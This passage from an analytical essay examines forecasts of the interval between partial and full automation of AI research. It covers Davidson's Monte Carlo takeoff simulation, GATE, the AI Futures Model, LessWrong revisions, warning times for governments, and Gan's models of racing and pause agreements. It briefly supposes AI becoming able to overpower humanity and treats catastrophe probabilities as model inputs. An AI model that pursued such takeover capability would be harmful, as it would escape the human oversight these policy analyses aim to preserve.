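Published dates can easily mislead. In the same comment, the reader found a median of December 2028 for SAR, a month after the median for TED-AI. This order can't be right if AI that outdoes experts at virtually everything can also do AI research. Perhaps Kokotajlo's adjustment shortened the time to TED-AI but left the date for SAR unchanged.

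The reader also compared two displays of the forecast based on coding speed-ups. One put AC in November 2027 and SAR in June 2028, seven months apart. The other gave medians of October 2027 and November 2028, 13 months apart. The first display probably shows a single simulation with median settings, which leaves out the slow cases that push back the median for SAR. Using seven months as the interval would therefore date SAR about five months too early.

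The sum was also soon out of date. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. With an 18-month interval, AC would have had to arrive by about the end of June 2026 for TED-AI to meet that date, well before any of the medians published in August.

### Checking a published sum

Before relying on a date that someone has reached by adding an interval, it is worth checking:

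- whether the early forecast and the interval use the same milestone, including the tasks it covers and what counts as being able to do them;
- whether both assume the same growth in compute and algorithms, the same help from AI, and the same policies on slowing development;
- whether they come from the same forecaster at about the same time, and include the same adjustments;
- what stayed fixed if the forecaster has changed the interval, and whether the new evidence was about the early tasks or the last ones;
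- whether the dates are medians, most likely years or the output of a single simulation, and how the forecaster combined the uncertainty;
- whether the forecaster has also published a direct forecast of full automation, which is usually a better guide to their view than the sum.

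## Testing how much the final date depends on the interval

A forecaster who adds an interval to the date of an early milestone can change the inputs to see how far the final date moves. Davidson varied all the inputs of his simulation together, then one at a time. In his results, the training requirement affects the date of full automation far more than the interval does, partly because his date for 20%-AI was so uncertain. Errors in the interval matter much more for a forecaster who can date the early milestone to within a few years.

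### Ten thousand simulated intervals

Davidson gave each input a best guess, a "conservative" value that lengthens the interval, and an "aggressive" value that shortens it. He then ran the simulation 10,000 times. In each run, each input had a 50% chance of falling between its conservative value and its best guess, and otherwise fell between its best guess and its aggressive value.

Davidson also correlated some of the inputs. If spending on software research grew quickly in a run, spending on chip research usually did too. A high training requirement tended to come with a wide gap and with slower growth in investment, since a budget that is already large is harder to multiply. These correlations make extreme results more common, because several inputs that slow automation are more likely to occur in the same run. He suspects he made the correlations too strong, which would make the range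 of results too wide. But he also kept every input between its conservative and aggressive values, which makes the range too narrow.

When a run implied that too much had already been automated, the simulation redrew every input except the training requirement, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. The smaller gap explains about one year of the difference between the five-year interval in Davidson's best-guess scenario and the simulation's three-year median. Another year comes from runs in which AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

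Davidson then repeated the whole exercise with a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36:

| Percentile | Full automation (10^36) | Interval (10^36) | Full automation (10^31) | Interval (10^31) | Davidson's adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 0.8 years | 2027.0 | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2.9 years | 2033.7 | 1.7 years | 3 years |
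| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 years | 2054.9 | 6.1 years | 20 years |

Lowering the requirement by a factor of 100,000 brings the median date of full automation forward by almost ten years but shortens the median interval by about one year. Most of the change in the date comes from reaching 20% automation sooner.

The last column starts from the 10^36 results and includes Davidson's adjustments for sudden jumps and delays. The possibility of jumps adds about ten percentage points to the chance of an interval under one year. Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a large jump around the human range. The delays generally make intervals about 30% longer.

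The full results, in *Monte Carlo analysis*, put the median date for 20%-AI at 2038.3. Adding the median interval gives 2041.2, two years before the same simulation's median date for full automation. The dates differ partly because runs that reach 20%-AI later tend to have longer intervals, and partly because the published intervals leave out the 11% of runs that don't reach full automation by 2100.

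*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians for the same model, 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for the interval, so the figure of 2.9 years is not reliable to a tenth of a year.

### Which inputs matter most

In the second test, Davidson moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value and left the others alone. These had the largest effects on the interval, in order:

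1. the training requirement;
2. the effective compute gap;
3. how much faster research goes when research effort doubles;
4. the returns to software research;
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy;
6. how much the tasks that AI can't do yet hold back research;
7. how far extra computing power at run time can make up for a smaller training run.

A ranking by effect on the date of full automation would look different. The last item on the list has a modest effect on the interval, but including it brings full automation forward by about five years in the best-guess scenario. Developers could make up for less training by letting a model think for longer. Davidson's example is an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He calculates that by the time a developer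 could afford a training run of 10^36 FLOP, there would be enough chips to run about ten trillion copies of the resulting AI. Developers could use some of that computing power for longer thinking, and so reach full automation with a training run one to three orders of magnitude smaller.

Changing one input at a time also misses the effects of combinations. Most intervals of less than a year come from runs in which both the gap and the largest training run's share of the world's chips are small, so a developer can cross most of the gap by buying more chips. In other runs with intervals this short, AI has already taken over much of AI research by the time it reaches 20% of the wider economy. A small gap alone shortens the interval less.

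### The same test on GATE and the AI Futures Model

By default, GATE sets the training requirement for full automation at 10^36.5 FLOP, 10.8 OOMs above the largest training run of early 2025. At the recent growth rate of 1.03 OOMs a year, training runs would reach that level in mid-2035. Raising the gap's share of that distance from 0.4 to 0.8, the two ends of Epoch AI's suggested range, doubles the interval from 4.2 to 8.4 years. Full automation still arrives in mid-2035, because only the start of the interval moves, from spring 2031 to early 2027. By contrast, lowering the training requirement to 10^33 FLOP brings full automation forward by more than three years. These figures leave out any feedback from automation. With feedback, a wide gap would bring the date of full automation forward.

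The AI Futures Project ran a basic sensitivity test on its model and made the five most influential inputs the main sliders on the model's website. The final date also depends heavily on whose forecast of the interval is used. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by late October 2026 the published medians for the time from the Automated Coder (AC) to TED-AI ranged from 9 to 18 months, while the 90th percentiles ranged from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Added to Kokotajlo's August median for AC, November 2027, the shortest and longest medians give August 2028 and May 2029. The lowest and highest 90th percentiles give mid-2031 and spring 2043, a gap of about 12 years.

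These ranges also show that the interval has become more important. In Davidson's simulation, the 10th and 90th percentiles for 20%-AI were 60 years apart, compared with less than 12 for the interval, so most of the uncertainty about full automation came from the date of 20%-AI. Kokotajlo's August range for AC was just over three years wide, so his final date depends mostly on the interval, as it does for anyone who thinks the early milestone has already passed. Lifland's range for AC ran to 2070, so his final date still depends heavily on when the interval starts.

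### Revisions to the early date and to the interval

The 2025 rerun that moved full automation to about 2030 came from a post on LessWrong, whose author changed two inputs. The first was the growth of effective compute, which rose from about 2.5-fold a year to 12-fold. The second was the training requirement. The author judged that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and estimated its training compute at 10^27 effective FLOP. Davidson's figures put two OOMs between 1% and 20% automation and four more between 20% and 100%, so from 2.5% about 5.3 were left:

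10^27 × 10^5.3 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

| Change to the best-guess scenario | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Less favourable assumptions gave 2035, more favourable ones gave 2026, and the author's average was 2030. "Crunch time", the post's term for the period from society's "wake-up" to full automation, shrank only from about four years to two or three. The two changes therefore mainly affect the early date.

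The update's method makes the final date more sensitive to the gap, though, because it starts from what AI can do now and adds the gap, whereas Davidson worked back from the requirement for full automation. If the gap is two OOMs wider than Davidson thought, the requirement rises by two OOMs, and full automation comes almost two years later at 12-fold annual growth, before counting AI's help. The 2.5% estimate matters less, because the requirement changes by only about one OOM across the range the author considered, 1% to 10%.

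So far the update has held up fairly well. In its central scenario, AI can do at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, and AI can probably already do that much of Anthropic's research. The scenario then goes to 50% by the end of 2027 and 100% by the end of 2028, and the second of these steps covers much more of the interval than the first.

An earlier review on LessWrong gives five separate reasons to expect later dates than Davidson's. It accepts his feedback loop between automation, investment and research but sees obstacles that could slow it:

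| Obstacle | Reviewer's estimate of the delay | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written text and copyright lawsuits make training data worse | Possibly years | Both |
| Existing kinds of model lack common sense, so people stay in charge of safety-critical work | Indefinite | Interval |
| Automation raises economic output less than Davidson assumes, which leaves less money to invest | Not stated | Interval |
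| Additional researchers duplicate more of one another's work | Five years | Both |
| China invades Taiwan and cuts off the supply of advanced chips | 20 months | Whichever period it falls in |

Worse data would slow all progress, but the reviewer also thinks it could leave many sectors practically immune to automation. That would lengthen the interval far more than it would delay the start date. The argument about economic output hardly affects the start date, since AI adds little to output before it can do 20% of the work.

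The argument about common sense would have the largest effect on the interval, because AI could do the easy 20% of tasks without common sense. Part of the evidence for this argument is out of date. The reviewer found no sign that language models could reason abstractly, and AI has since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. But the last part of the interval depends on AI being reliable enough to run safety-critical systems alone, which is different from solving problems with checkable answers.

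The five-year estimate for duplicated work comes from an extreme setting in Davidson's model. The model raises research effort to a power, normally 0.7, so doubling the effort makes research about 1.6 times as fast. The reviewer lowered the power to 0.1, so that doubling the effort made research only 7% faster, and full automation moved from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who made the same change with more aggressive settings got a delay of two or three years. The commenter also pointed out that AI which does half of each researcher's work makes the same people faster, and doesn't add people who might duplicate one another's efforts. This is a good reason not to apply the full penalty while AI is only assisting, but a weaker one once developers run millions of separate AI researchers.

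### How much warning partial automation gives

If the early milestone is near, the interval has little effect on whether full automation arrives within a few decades. If AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030, Davidson's adjusted range of 0.3 to 20 years puts full automation between 2030 and 2050. Someone deciding whether to train for a 40-year career can plan for full automation during that career wherever the date falls in that range. An interval of 50 years, like the one the 2018 conference attendees implied, would change the answer by moving full automation to 2080.

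Governments that plan to wait for partial automation before they act depend on the interval much more. Suppose a government starts preparing a measure, such as a new regulator or a system of income support, on the day AI reaches 20%. Interpolating between Davidson's percentiles gives the approximate chance that full automation arrives before the measure is ready:

| Time needed to prepare | Simulation, 10^36 FLOP | Simulation, 10^31 FLOP | Davidson's adjusted view |
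|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 years | 35% | 55% | 40% |
| 5 years | 65% | 85% | 65% |

The simulated median warning is 2.9 years with the higher training requirement and 1.7 years with the lower one, so a two-year project would probably be ready in time in the first case and probably wouldn't be in the second. People will also take time to agree that AI has reached 20%. If that takes a year, the median warnings fall to 1.9 and 0.7 years.

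A government might instead wait for economic growth to speed up. In Davidson's simulation, world output doubles every 21 years when full automation is ten years away, which is close to normal growth. It doubles every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away and every 2.4 years when it is two years away. A government that waited for clearly abnormal growth might therefore have two to five years before full automation. The real warning is probably shorter, because the simulation assumes that employers use AI as soon as they can. Davidson expects the gap between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to output and AI being able to overpower humanity to be many years shorter than the model suggests. He thinks AI could become able to overpower humanity before it adds that much to output.

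Acting on an earlier signal gives governments more time. The simulation's median date for investors' "wake-up", at about 6% of tasks, is 2036.6, almost two years before the median for 20%. But a few isolated successes could take AI to 6% without much more automation following soon, so governments would have to accept more false alarms.

### Eighteen months as an input to policy

Some research on slowing AI development now takes the interval as given. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes ways to control the arrival of AI above a chosen level of ability. Its worked example allows 18 months from AC to TED-AI at full speed and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The economist Li Gan based three papers on these figures and tested the effect of changing the 18-month interval.

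Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three companies racing one another with the same companies under a common rule that serves their joint interests. The model treats slower development as safer because it leaves more time for safety research. In this table, the rewards for getting ahead stay at the level that fits an 18-month interval:

| Full-speed interval | Interval under a common rule | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
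|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 63 months | 77% | 10% |
| 12 months | 65 months | 79% | 8% |
| 18 months | 69 months | 75% | 6% |
| 24 months | 74 months | 70% | 5% |
| 36 months | 84 months | 66% | 4% |

The main conclusion, that a common rule would make development much slower and safer, holds at every interval length. The probabilities come from the assumed 75%, so they illustrate the model and aren't forecasts.

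The model's account of why companies race is less robust to changes in the interval. Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing companies would devote half of their computing power to research, but no strength of competition produces that result if the interval is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter interval concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a month of delay adds more to cumulative risk through longer exposure (6.4% when the interval is nine months, compared with 2.6% when it is 18). The delay still gives safety researchers about as much extra knowledge.

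This failure matters because 18 months is at the top of the range of published medians, and some of that range lies below 13. Gan's other two papers test only a longer interval, 36 months. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any milestone by more than a year. This is possible only if safety research is productive enough:

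minimum productivity = months of safety research needed ÷ (full-speed interval + 12)

Productivity is relative to the level that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example, and the months needed assume that all computing power goes to safety research at that level. With an 18-month interval, safety research needs 17.2 months out of 30, so the minimum is 0.57. With 36 months, it falls to 0.50. Putting a nine-month interval into the same model, with the same risk cap, gives about 15.2 months out of 21, or 0.72. Shortening the interval from 18 months to nine therefore makes the two promises harder to keep together, because it cuts the time available by nine months but the time needed by only about two.

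Gan considers a policy in which a company spends a year on safety research, then resumes development while using all its spare computing power for safety. The company serves nobody until development is complete, so customers lose more when the interval is longer. They lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services if the full-speed interval is 18 months, and 43% if it is 36 months.

The length of the interval has almost no effect on how long a pause agreement between two rival countries could last. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, cooperation holds while each country would still have time to respond if the other secretly resumed development. Doubling the interval from 18 to 36 months moves the last date at which the agreement is sustainable only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. This is largely because Gan assumes in both cases that the weaker country starts six months behind and needs a year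 to catch up with a paused leader. The interval has a larger effect on the agreement's benefit. After a three-year pause that both countries respect, the chance of catastrophe is 2.3% with the 18-month interval and 10.3% with the 36-month one.
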